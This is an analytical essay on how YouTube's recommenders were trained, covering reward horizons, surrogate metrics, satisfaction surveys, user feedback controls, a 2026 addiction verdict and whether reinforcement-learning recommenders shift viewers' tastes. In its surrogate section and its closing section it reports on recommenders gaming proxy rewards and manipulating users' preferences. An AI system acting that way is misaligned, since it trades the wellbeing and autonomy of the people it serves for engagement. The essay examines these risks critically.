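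YouTube's use of REINFORCE is much better documented than its use of SlateQ. Chen and colleagues describe a model in production and say which changes they launched. Neither version of the SlateQ paper reports a launch after the three-week test, though YouTube may have launched the ranker without publishing anything about it. YouTube did later launch a learned ranking function, but that is a separate system, so its launch doesn't show whether SlateQ went into production.

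## How far ahead the system looked

Google's papers on its recommenders use "long-term" for anything from the rest of an evening to half a year. A viewer who clicks the first episode of a series on baking bread may watch two more videos in the same session, return on Thursday for the second episode, and, over several months, go from opening YouTube now and then to opening it most days. The series may also benefit her life, because she learns to bake and is glad she did.

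These four outcomes can conflict. Once she can bake, she may stop watching baking videos, which is fine for her but lowers her viewing. Another person may visit every day out of a habit they would like to break. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) focuses on what people want over the long run. It treats widespread regret, or reports of lost self-control, as a sign that a platform is failing its users, and suggests using outside surveys of regret to check a company's claims.

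### Four to ten hours

Chen and colleagues present their REINFORCE recommender as a way to maximize each user's "long term satisfaction with the system". The return it learned from adds up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, which in practice covers the session and perhaps a second visit on the same day. If someone starts watching at eight in the evening, the return can include what they watch until some point between midnight and six in the morning, but not a visit the next evening.

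The paper doesn't state the value of its discount factor, but it explains that discounting reduces the variance of the gradient. Its stated objective adds up rewards at full value, and the discount applies only when the program estimates how to improve the policy. The later a reward comes, the more it depends on things other than the recommendation, such as a phone call or the viewer's bedtime, so counting it in full adds noise. Engineers choose the discount to keep training stable, but it also determines how much later rewards count and therefore which video scores higher, as in the comedy clips and the bread episode.

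A short window also helps the model keep up with new videos. During the live tests, it trained continuously on events less than 24 hours old. A return covering a month would be incomplete until the month ended.

### What a visit next week is worth

SlateQ could look further ahead. Its live version learned from pairs of consecutive homepage visits and followed each viewer for up to $N$ days, though Ie and colleagues don't disclose $N$. Two visits may be ten minutes or ten days apart, and a discount applied once per visit would treat both gaps alike. They therefore discount by elapsed time. Relative to a reward at time $t_1$, a reward at the next visit, at time $t_2$, is multiplied by

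$$\gamma^{(t_2-t_1)/c}$$

where $c$ sets the time scale. They don't publish $\gamma$ or $c$ either, so the weights below are only an illustration, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Time scale $c$ | Ten minutes later | One day later | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.00000002 |
| 6 hours | 0.997 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 1 day | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Suppose a video brings someone back a week later for an hour of viewing that wouldn't otherwise have happened. With a time scale of six hours, that hour counts as 3.1 minutes, so the recommender would instead show a video that adds five minutes tonight. With a time scale of one day, the hour counts as 28.7 minutes, so the recommender would show the first video. If $N$ is less than 7, the hour doesn't count.

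Even this figure overstates how much a future visit counts, because a single recommendation rarely decides whether someone comes back. If the video raises the chance of that hour-long visit by one percentage point, the expected gain is 0.6 minutes before discounting and about two seconds after discounting on the six-hour scale.

The printed training algorithm lists a discount rate among its parameters but leaves it out of the line that computes the training target, so it doesn't indicate how strongly the live system discounted later visits. Ie and colleagues say that very long horizons, such as a customer's lifetime value, are often a problem for any reinforcement-learning method. SlateQ's objective thus extends across visits, probably over days, and is still a sum of engagement.

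### Rewarding new interests

In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the reward so that the REINFORCE model would help people find new interests, then checked whether people came back more often. The paper doesn't name the platform, but it modifies YouTube's REINFORCE recommender and describes a service with billions of users, so the tests very probably ran on YouTube. This exploration was meant to benefit viewers directly, unlike the random sampling in the 2019 paper, which was meant to gather better training data.

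The researchers tried three methods. *Entropy regularization* adds a bonus to the objective for spreading probability more evenly across videos. *Intrinsic motivation* multiplies a video's return by a constant if the viewer responds well to it and its topic is missing from their recent history. The topics are 10,000 clusters, computed from which videos people watch one after another. The *actionable representation* marks such discoveries in the viewer's history so that the network can learn to follow them up.

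In the live test, the multiplier was 4, so a video on a new topic with a return of 3 counted as much as a familiar comedy clip with a return of 12. A video that nobody clicked still had a return of zero, so the multiplier did not reward the model for nominating unfamiliar videos that viewers ignored.

A topic counted as new if the viewer had not interacted with it in the past seven days. In the training data, 19% of cases qualified for the bonus, compared with 12% when the history went back a year. In more than a third of the qualifying cases, therefore, the viewer had already interacted with the topic within the past year.

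Before the methods went live, Chen and colleagues compared them on nearly a billion logged user histories, holding out 1% for evaluation. Accuracy here measures how well the model's top 50 videos match what people later chose. Serendipity measures how often a recommended video is on a new topic and interests the viewer.

| Training method | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Topic serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
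| Original REINFORCE | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Entropy regularization | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
| Intrinsic motivation and marked discoveries | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 |

In live tests, entropy regularization brought no significant improvement. Intrinsic motivation was tested for six weeks and significantly raised the platform's main measure of user enjoyment and the number of days on which people returned. Users in that test also watched more topics than the control group, and the gap widened from week to week. Marking discoveries as well brought a further gain in a two-week test. More "casual" users, those active on one to four days out of 14, became "core" users than with intrinsic motivation alone.

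Chen and colleagues infer that serendipity improves the long-term experience and that variety alone doesn't. Their comparison partly supports this, because entropy regularization made recommendations as varied as the other methods did. But it also made them less accurate, which could explain its failure to improve that experience equally well. Chen and colleagues also tried defining novelty by a video's creator instead of its topic, and this had no effect on enjoyment.

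The paper shows the sizes of the live gains only in charts and doesn't define its enjoyment measure. It is also unclear whether a casual user who becomes a core user during a two-week test has made a lasting change or is just more active than usual for those two weeks.

### Why engineers use stand-ins for later visits

Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* why it is difficult to train a recommender by rewarding it when people keep coming back. They studied an unnamed platform with billions of users, again with the REINFORCE recommender. Of two million people who started out as infrequent visitors, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later. Over ten months, the median time for such a change was 14 weeks. A model rewarded for this change would typically get the reward about three months after its recommendations,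 and nearly all its training examples would show no change.

The effect of any one recommendation on later viewing is also hard to detect. Suppose half of all viewers come back next week and watch for an hour, and the rest don't return. The average is 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 30. A video that raises the share who return from 50% to 51% adds 0.6 minutes to the average. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference $\delta$ when the standard deviation is $\sigma$ takes about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ people in each group, which here means 40,000. If the same video also adds two minutes of viewing tonight, with a standard deviation of 10, 400 people in each group are enough to detect that increase.

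If engineers ran every A/B test for half a year, they would test far fewer ideas and might leave people with a worse recommender for months. So they look for a *surrogate*, an early outcome that predicts a later one. The practice comes from medicine, where a trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. In *The Surrogate Index*, Chetty, Athey and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates to estimate a treatment's long-term effect.

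Wang and colleagues looked for behaviours that distinguish people who later visit more often. As infrequent visitors became frequent ones, the share of items they watched for a long time or mostly finished rose from under 20% to 46%. The share of their topics that they returned to repeatedly rose from 15.3% to 46.9%. They watched a wider range of topics but also concentrated more on their favourites.

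The researchers then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from about four weeks of behaviour who would be a frequent visitor at the end of the five months. Given one person who became frequent and one who didn't, it gave the first a higher score 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who had watched similar amounts at the start, the figure fell to between 57% and 63%, which isn't much better than guessing what an individual will do.

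Two measures predicted later visits most consistently: the variety of topics and the time between visits to the homepage. Wang and colleagues put each one into the reward in a separate experiment. For variety, they used entropy, $D = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of a person's viewing in topic $i$ over two weeks. If a video changes the entropy from $D_{\text{before}}$ to $D_{\text{after}}$, its original return $R^o$ becomes

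$$R = R^o \cdot e^{\,5\,(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})}$$

For example, a viewer might have watched eight comedy videos and two cooking videos, with one topic per video for simplicity. A ninth comedy video would make their viewing less varied, so its return is multiplied by 0.88. A third cooking video gets a multiplier of 1.53, and a first chess lecture gets 3.65. A chess lecture with a return of 3 would therefore count for slightly more than a comedy video with a return of 12.

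The homepage reward is simpler. It multiplies the earlier video's return by $1+c$ if the person comes back to the homepage within a set time and finds something they watch properly. Of the values tested, $c=10$ worked best, which turns a return of 12 into 132. The paper doesn't give the time limit.

In live tests, the variety reward raised the main enjoyment measure and a proxy for long-term visiting, and the gains grew during the experiment. The homepage reward increased visits, mostly among people who had visited infrequently, and the number of items that satisfied them. The sizes of these gains appear only in charts, as in the 2021 paper. Wang and colleagues don't report following the test groups for five months, so the evidence that these rewards keep people coming back for that long is still indirect.

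### How a surrogate can fail

A behaviour can predict later visits without causing them. Someone who has just retired may explore more topics and also spend more time on YouTube for the next year, whatever it recommends. Wang and colleagues argue that a behaviour is more likely to be a cause if it remains a strong predictor when they resample the users. This argument is weak because each resample contains its share of recent retirees. The A/B tests are better evidence, since random assignment puts similar numbers of retirees in both groups.

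Optimizing a surrogate can also make it stop predicting the long-term outcome. Suppose that 20% of occasional viewers return to the homepage on the same day, and that 30% of those later become regulars, compared with 10% of the rest. Overall, 14% become regulars. Engineers might predict that doubling same-day returns to 40% would raise the overall share to 18%, but that assumes the additional returning viewers would also become regulars at the 30% rate.

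But suppose the model doubles the number of people who return by recommending videos that end on cliffhangers. The extra people come back to find out what happened, but are no more attached to YouTube than before. Only 10% of them become regulars, so the total stays at 14%. If the cliffhangers annoy them and only 5% become regulars, the total falls to 13%, even though the surrogate has doubled.

The original correlation was real, but it came from people who returned for their own reasons. Training searches for whatever raises the reward, including methods that were rare in the original data. Wang and colleagues guard against the crudest methods by counting only visits on which people watch something properly, but visits prompted by a good cliffhanger would still count. Using a surrogate to compare two finished systems is safer, but engineers may still keep building whatever scores well.

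Short tests can also miss benefits that appear only after people get used to a change. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* describes such changes and warns that treating short-term results as long-term ones can lead a company to make bad decisions. Short tests can also overstate a benefit when people enjoy a change mainly because it is new.

Even a surrogate that predicts visits perfectly measures only visits. If a recommender led an occasional viewer to open YouTube every night and wish they didn't, it would succeed on every measure in these experiments except possibly enjoyment, which the papers don't define.

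### Later choices and undiscovered videos

The REINFORCE system scored each recommendation by what followed it in the logs, where older systems had made the later choices. A better reward doesn't solve this problem, but the actor-critic method that Chen, Xu and colleagues (2022) used in *Off-Policy Actor-critic for Recommender Systems* can address it. An actor-critic system has a policy, the actor, and a second network, the critic, which estimates the return of each choice if the policy in training makes all the later ones.

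In the Spanish course example, a critic could learn from the few sessions with both lessons that the second is worth 30 minutes. If the new policy would recommend the second lesson next, the critic would estimate the first lesson's value at 33 minutes instead of its logged average of 13.4. But the critic's estimates can be wrong, and the policy will then be trained on those errors. The horizon also still depends on the reward the engineers define and the discount they choose, so adding a critic doesn't extend it by itself.

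Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Value of Exploration*, studied a longer-term benefit of showing viewers unknown videos. If a few people like one, the system can recommend it to everyone else. An ordinary A/B test misses this benefit because the control group's recommender can also use the discovery, while only the test group is shown the unknown videos that people don't like. The researchers note that such tests often show no effect on engagement, or a negative one.

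The researchers divided both the users and the videos between the two groups, so that discoveries in one couldn't help the other. In a three-month study of a short-form video platform, exploration increased the number of videos that found an audience. Cristos Goodrow is a co-author, so the platform was probably YouTube Shorts. The study connects the larger supply of videos to viewers through a measure called "satisfied daily active users". This combines satisfaction with coming back, but a person can be satisfied each day and still think they watch too much.

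### The system in 2025 and 2026

Google's most recent papers describe a system that uses more machine learning, but they don't establish that it looks further ahead. The watch-page ranker in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* still trains on behaviour within sessions.

| Objective | What training rewards | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (2019) | User activity over 4–10 hours | Later in the session |
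| SlateQ (2019) | Engagement over up to $N$ days | Across visits |
| User exploration (2021) | The REINFORCE return, times 4 for a new topic | Not stated; tests measured visits over weeks |
| Surrogates (2022) | The REINFORCE return, adjusted for variety or homepage visits | Months, by prediction |
| Watch-page ranker (2026) | Behaviour within sessions | Later in the session |

None of these objectives directly rewards a visit months later or a benefit to the viewer's life. YouTube also uses survey answers in training, and these come closest to measuring such a benefit.

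The largest recent change is in candidate generation. PLUM, the language-model generator that He and colleagues described in 2025, represents each video as a short sequence of codes. It recommends videos by generating their codes, much as a chatbot generates words, instead of comparing a viewer's state with the stored numbers for millions of videos. Similar videos share some codes, which helps the model handle videos that few people have watched.

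How far ahead a code-generating recommender looks depends on how engineers train it. They could train it to predict the next video someone will watch, which would make it myopic, or give more weight to examples that led to further visits. They could also train it with REINFORCE, since a language model already assigns a probability to each possible output.

It is unclear whether YouTube still uses REINFORCE. The 2021 and 2022 papers report tests of changes to the REINFORCE recommender on live users, so it was in service at least until then. A descendant of the 2019 system was probably still nominating videos alongside PLUM in 2025, but it could have kept the network's design and changed how the network learns. Google has not published a statement that YouTube retired REINFORCE or that it still uses it in 2026.

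Google also hasn't disclosed the discount factor or time scale for any of these models, or whether the surrogate rewards became a permanent part of YouTube after testing. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much weight today's recommender gives to a visit next week, or be sure that it gives any.

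## Satisfaction surveys as a training signal

YouTube can record how long people watch a video, but it has to ask them whether they were glad they watched it. It surveys some viewers, asking them to rate a video they watched from one to five stars. The minutes they spent on that video count as *valued watch time* only if they give it four or five stars. YouTube also asks people to explain high and low ratings, for example whether a video was inspirational or meaningful, but these answers don't affect whether the minutes count.

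Few people answer satisfaction surveys. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which added survey answers to the reward, reports a response rate of about 2%. Surveys interrupt people, so the platform asks about only a small part of what they watch, and there are thousands of clicks and views for every answer. The paper doesn't name the platform, but it is very probably YouTube, because the paper builds on YouTube's REINFORCE recommender and shares two authors, Minmin Chen and Ed Chi, with the 2019 paper on that recommender.

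Not every viewer answers the surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how every other viewer would have rated each video. If someone watches a video for 12 minutes and the model gives an 80% chance that they would rate it four or five stars, a natural estimate of the valued watch time is 9.6 minutes, though YouTube's public description doesn't give a formula. Engineers hold back some answers from training and check the predictions against them.

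### Who answers the survey

The held-back answers can be used to check how accurate the model's predicted ratings are for people who answer surveys, but not for people who ignore them.

Suppose 10,000 people watch a video and all of them get the survey. Half are regular viewers of the channel and half are newcomers.

| | Regular viewers | Newcomers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
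| Satisfied viewers | 4,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Response rate | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Answers | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Answers with four or five stars | 135 | 15 | 150 |

The survey suggests that 75% of viewers were satisfied, but the true figure is 60%.

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each answer by the probability of getting it, much as importance weighting makes rarely shown videos count for more. Each satisfied regular who answers then counts as about 33 people and each satisfied newcomer as 100, which gives the correct total of $135/0.03 + 15/0.01 = 6{,}000$ satisfied viewers. In live tests, ranking videos with the corrected predictions led to higher satisfaction.

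This only works if satisfied and dissatisfied people of the same kind are equally likely to answer. Suppose 30 of the 1,500 happy newcomers respond but only 20 of the 3,500 unhappy ones do. The newcomers' response rate is still 1%, so the weights stay the same, but the corrected estimate is now $4{,}500 + 3{,}000 = 7{,}500$, or 75%. The engineers couldn't detect this error from the survey data, because the people who didn't answer left no ratings.

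Most of the answers in the 2021 study were positive. Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest that people tend to respond about videos they found very satisfying. It is also possible that people mostly choose videos they like.

A/B tests don't remove the problem either, because people in a randomized test still choose whether to answer, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out. If a new recommender annoys some viewers so much that they close the app before answering the survey, its average rating could go up.

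### A late-night binge

Even if everyone answered honestly, the result would depend on what the survey asks and when. Suppose that at eleven at night a man starts watching 25-minute videos about restoring old tools. He watches six and would give each one four stars. When his alarm goes off at seven, he wishes he had gone to bed instead. On Sunday he thinks about how he wants to spend his evenings and decides that two such videos are a good use of an evening, because he is learning a craft, but six are too many.

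| Question | When he answers | Minutes he considers well spent |
|---|---|---|
| How satisfying was this video? | Just after watching | 150 |
| Are you glad you stayed up? | The next morning | 0 |
| How much of this do you want in an evening? | After some thought | 50 |

Valued watch time is based on the first question. The survey asks about one video, but the man's complaint is about how many videos he watched and how late. Even if the survey reached him the next morning, he might give the fifth video four stars because it was a good video.

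Other platforms ask similar questions. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video service that asks people whether they are satisfied with the current video, on about 0.5% of views. According to the paper, the answers reflect people's immediate experience, which it treats as close to their true satisfaction.

Later regret isn't always a better guide. In the morning the man counts none of the 150 minutes as valuable, mostly because he is tired, although he was right to watch the first two videos. Someone else might find a documentary about a famine hard to sit through, give it three stars, and be glad a year later to have seen it. People's considered judgments are probably closest to what "value" should mean, but they are also the hardest to collect, because they take time to form and may concern a habit more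 than any particular video.

The timing of a survey can change which video ranks first. Of the three invented videos compared earlier, C, the long video that people later regret, ranked above B, the useful tutorial, on watch time. Suppose that 60% of C's viewers would give it four or five stars right away but only 15% would a day later, and that satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for equally long.

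| Video | Minutes watched per 1,000 impressions | Share giving four or five stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| B | 240 | 90% | 216 |
| C, rated right away | 1,200 | 60% | 720 |
| C, rated a day later | 1,200 | 15% | 180 |

B ranks first only if fewer than 18% of C's viewers rate C highly. With an immediate survey, C would therefore still rank first, although 40% of its viewers were already dissatisfied.

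### A ranker with two kinds of objective

The 2016 ranker mainly predicted watch time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a later ranker for the list beside a playing video, which predicts several viewer reactions to each of a few hundred candidates. Its objectives cover engagement, including clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, including likes, ratings and dismissals, in which a viewer asks YouTube to remove a recommendation.

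The system combines these predictions into one score by "weighted multiplication". Zhao and colleagues don't print the formula, but a common version raises each prediction to a power and multiplies the results. With only two predictions, expected minutes $m$ and expected stars $q$, the score would be

$$m^a\,q^b$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, a video with 12 expected minutes and 3 stars scores 36, and one with 6 expected minutes and 4.5 stars scores 27. If $b$ is 2 instead, the scores are 108 and 121.5, so the second video ranks higher.

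The engineers set the weights by hand, looking for the best performance on both engagement and satisfaction. They can't derive the weights from the logs, because viewers' behaviour doesn't show how many minutes of watching an extra star is worth. The paper doesn't disclose the values they chose.

Predicting many things with one network can also make each prediction worse, since what helps predict a click may not help predict a rating. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave the network several small subnetworks, called experts, and had it learn a separate mixture of them for each objective. They compared this design with networks in which the objectives shared everything.

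| Design | Multiplications | Time spent watching | Survey ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 3.7 million | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Everything shared | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

At each size, the network with experts did better on both engagement and satisfaction, so the two don't always conflict. A better prediction of what someone wants can improve both. The two columns measure different things, so the larger percentages for survey ratings don't mean that satisfaction got priority.

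The ranker also corrects for *position bias*, viewers' tendency to click whatever is near the top. Without a correction, a video could get clicks because of its position, and the next model, trained on those clicks, would keep it there. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that receives the video's position and the type of device. During training, the system adds the side network's output to the main network's prediction.

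Suppose 10% of people click a video in first place, but only 4% click an equally good one in fifth. Logistic regression uses the logarithm of the odds, which is −2.20 for the first video and −3.18 for the second. The side network can account for the 0.98 gap, so the main network can give both videos the same score. When the system ranks new candidates, it leaves the position blank.

In a live test, this raised engagement by 0.24%, whereas giving the position directly to the main network lowered it by 0.07%. The correction makes clicks a fairer measure of which videos attract people, but it doesn't help identify the videos they are glad to have watched.

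### Survey predictions in the REINFORCE reward

Christakopoulou and colleagues changed what the REINFORCE generator, the earlier stage of the pipeline, learns to nominate. They added a second output to its network that predicts the probability that a viewer would give a video four or five stars. This output uses the same learned descriptions of viewers and videos as the policy, so it benefits from far more data than the surveys provide, but training it can't alter those descriptions.

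The researchers first examined more than two million interactions that had survey answers. People who gave higher ratings had typically watched more of the video, but those who watched the same fraction often gave very different ratings. Time spent predicted ratings less well than the identity of the video did. The viewer's state alone predicted ratings about as well as all the information about the video did, perhaps because some people rate nearly everything generously.

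Since most answers were positive, a model could look accurate by predicting that everyone is satisfied. To prevent this, Christakopoulou and colleagues gave negative answers more weight in training. Three or five times the normal weight worked best. They then adjusted the predicted probabilities to match the real share of positive answers.

The new reward multiplies the old engagement reward $R^e$ by a function of the predicted probability $p$:

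$$\tilde R = R^e \cdot f(p), \qquad f(p) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p > 0.75 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With minutes as the engagement reward, B's reward is $6 \cdot 0.9 = 5.4$ per click. C lasts 40 minutes, so at $p = 0.6$ plain multiplication would give it 24, but the threshold reduces that to zero. If the model predicted 0.8 for C, its reward would be 32. Above the threshold, higher predicted satisfaction can raise the reward by at most a third, while a longer video can multiply it several times.

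The threshold may also make the system learn less from viewers who rate strictly than from those who rate generously. If a viewer rarely gives more than three stars, and the model learns this, most of what they watch will have a reward of zero.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the multiplier applies to each video's own reward or to the return that follows it. The conference version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), doesn't either. In the earlier session, the bread episode leads to 8, 10 and 6 minutes of viewing. Suppose the predicted probabilities for the three videos are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the discount factor is 0.9. Multiplying each reward separately gives a return of $8 \cdot 0.9 + 0 + 0.81 \cdot 6 \cdot 0.8 = 11.1$. Multiplying the whole return by the first video's probability gives 19.7, which credits the bread episode for ten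 minutes that the viewer probably didn't enjoy.

### The live results

Christakopoulou and colleagues tested the new reward for over a month on a fixed group of users. The control group's generator learned from engagement alone.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
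| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The first two rows are the main results, and both are statistically significant. They combine actual engagement with predicted survey ratings, because there are too few real survey answers. The paper calls these predictions "ground truth", but they come from a separate model with a different design. If both models learned from people who like to answer surveys, they may make the same mistakes about everyone else.

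The other rows are better evidence because they record what viewers did or how they answered. The satisfaction model wasn't trained on likes, dislikes or dismissals, yet likes rose and the other two fell. Together, these rows are fairly good evidence that people got more videos they liked at the time and fewer they disliked. None of them measures whether people were glad the next day about how long they had watched.

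The threshold was important. When the researchers simply multiplied engagement by the predicted probability, unsatisfying engagement fell but satisfied engagement didn't rise significantly.

The paper doesn't report what happened to total engagement. If every minute counts as either satisfied or unsatisfying, and about 80% of viewing was satisfied initially, the total would be unchanged, because a 0.23% gain on that 80% would offset a 0.93% loss on the other 20%. If the satisfied share was higher, total viewing would have risen. The experiment therefore can't show whether YouTube would accept less viewing in return for more satisfaction.

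### Does engagement still come first?

YouTube tells creators that its algorithm aims to help people find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". But Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, argues in a 2022 study, *Does This Button Work?*, that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. As evidence, it cites the paper by Zhao and colleagues, which describes a system that balances the two.

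That paper shows that engineers have to make a trade-off, but it doesn't give the weights, so it can't show which side gets priority. The REINFORCE reward better supports Mozilla's view. It multiplies satisfaction by engagement, so a satisfying video gets a small reward if people watch little of it. A viewer who watches five good videos and loses sleep also produces a larger return than one who happily stops after the first.

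YouTube replies that it counts watch time only when people value it. In a question-and-answer session reported by Tubefilter (2021), Cristos Goodrow told creators that some people can watch a small part of a video and still be satisfied. He said the system may give more weight to total watch time for one viewer and to the share of the video watched for another. YouTube also says it demotes borderline content even when viewers say they are satisfied with it.

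The published experiments support YouTube's claim that survey answers affect what it recommends. They don't establish that YouTube maximizes long-term satisfaction, because the star ratings measure how people felt about individual videos they had recently watched. A change that raised satisfaction but reduced watch time would be the most informative case, because YouTube would have to choose between the two. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Christakopoulou and colleagues report such a case.

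### Telling YouTube to stop

Viewers can also state their wishes without waiting for a survey. The man who stayed up late might press "Not interested" on Sunday when he sees the next tool restoration video. That choice reflects his considered judgment better than a star rating given at one in the morning, but no such button lets him ask for two videos instead of six.

Mozilla tested whether the buttons work with data from 22,722 volunteers, who had received more than 567 million recommendations. They installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on each suggested video. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or nothing at all for the control group. Engadget reports how many unwanted recommendations each one prevented:

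| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even the most effective control let through more than half of the similar videos. According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, YouTube rejected the criticism, saying that Mozilla's method didn't account for how the controls work.

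Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a very different result for "Not interested" in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, and then repeatedly tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Of the methods tested, "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods significantly reduced the topic's recommendations beside a playing video.

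The two studies tested different situations. Liu and colleagues' automated accounts had simple histories and did nothing to contradict their feedback. Mozilla's volunteers could reject a video and then watch similar ones. They could also use YouTube's own buttons, which would blur the comparison between groups. Because they could reject videos on any subject, the researchers had to judge which later recommendations were similar, whereas Liu and colleagues followed four defined topics. The 88% figure shows what persistent use can achieve on the homepage, while the 11% is probably closer to what people experience when they press the button occasionally.

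In a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, Liu and colleagues found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. YouTube therefore can't conclude that people who don't press the button are content with what they see.

### Evidence from the courts

Lawsuits can make companies' internal documents public. The Los Angeles trial in which Goodrow testified ended in March 2026. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to Kaley, a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $6 million in total and assigned 30% of the responsibility to YouTube.

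Jurors had to decide whether the companies had designed their products negligently and failed to warn of the dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Instagram, YouTube found liable in lawsuit* (2026). The companies blamed Kaley's difficulties on her home life and the pandemic. Google also argued that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, before YouTube appealed, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

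The verdict doesn't establish what the ranker optimizes, because a jury can find a product's design negligent without determining how its ranker weighs watch time against survey answers. The documents that Kaley's lawyer showed Goodrow are more relevant, since they described engagement as a priority. But a company priority doesn't specify a ranking formula, and the press reports of that exchange don't give the weights or the discount factor. Hundreds of similar cases are now in the federal courts, where lawyers may obtain more detailed records.

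## Did the system learn to change viewers' tastes?

On February 11, 2019, Minmin Chen of Google Brain gave a talk about YouTube's REINFORCE recommender at the Melbourne conference where her team presented its paper on the system. The conference website lists her talk as the best presentation of its Industry Day (WSDM, 2019).

That June, The New York Times quoted a talk Chen had given at an AI conference in February, almost certainly this one. She called REINFORCE YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it was already starting to change users' behaviour. She said the system could "really lead the users toward a different state, versus recommending content that is familiar".

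According to the newspaper, YouTube's earlier recommender had kept people in narrow niches until they got bored, and Google's researchers wondered whether steering them elsewhere on the site would keep them watching for longer. The newspaper called the result "a kind of long-term addiction machine". Ditum's New Statesman article, *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers* (2019), treated the remark as a multinational company's boast about its power over its audience.

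A YouTube spokesman who heard a recording of the talk confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but disputed that it was the most successful change in two years. He said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by neutralizing the system's bias towards popular videos.

### What Chen's remark could mean

In the REINFORCE system, a viewer's "state" is a list of numbers summarizing their history, so anyone who watches a video on a new topic moves to a different state. On this reading, Chen was saying that the system could introduce people to something new. But Chen and colleagues also intend those numbers to capture a viewer's "evolving user interests", so a viewer who moves to a different state may well have different interests.

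The talk's published abstract is about scaling REINFORCE to millions of videos and correcting biases in logged data, and contains nothing about changing what people like. A workshop's list of invited speakers has nearly the same abstract for another talk by Chen. Both abstracts fit the spokesman's account, as does the test in which importance weights shifted nominations towards less common videos.

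His reply covers only the importance weights, which correct for popularity and would do so even if the reward counted only the next click. But the system also credited recommendations with later viewing, and the newspaper's interpretation depends on that. Both accounts can be true, since they describe different parts of the design.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The New York Times reported that sitewide views rose by nearly 1%, which it converted into millions of extra hours a day. The largest gain in the paper is 0.85%, but that is for watch time, and the number of videos viewed fell slightly in the same test. At a billion hours a day, 0.85% is 8.5 million hours, so the reported figure may have been for watch time.

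Companies also have reasons to make their technology sound powerful. In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, the political scientist Kevin Munger describes an interview in which a reporter said humans "tinker" with the algorithm. Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, interrupted to stress how advanced and scientific the work was. Munger thinks critics who describe an all-powerful algorithm are repeating the company's own story. Chen was speaking at an industry event, where presenters have a similar reason to emphasize what a system can do.

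### The argument that it would

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the general argument, which doesn't depend on Chen's remark, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) summarizes it as the claim that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might choose items both for their long-term influence on users and for how well they match users' present interests.

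In its strongest form, Russell's argument assumes only that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Nobody at the company has to want to change viewers, and the program doesn't have to understand psychology. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), including Russell, give two possible reasons for the difference in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*: there may be more content for some tastes, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with neutral ones. People whose choices are more predictable are also easier to serve.

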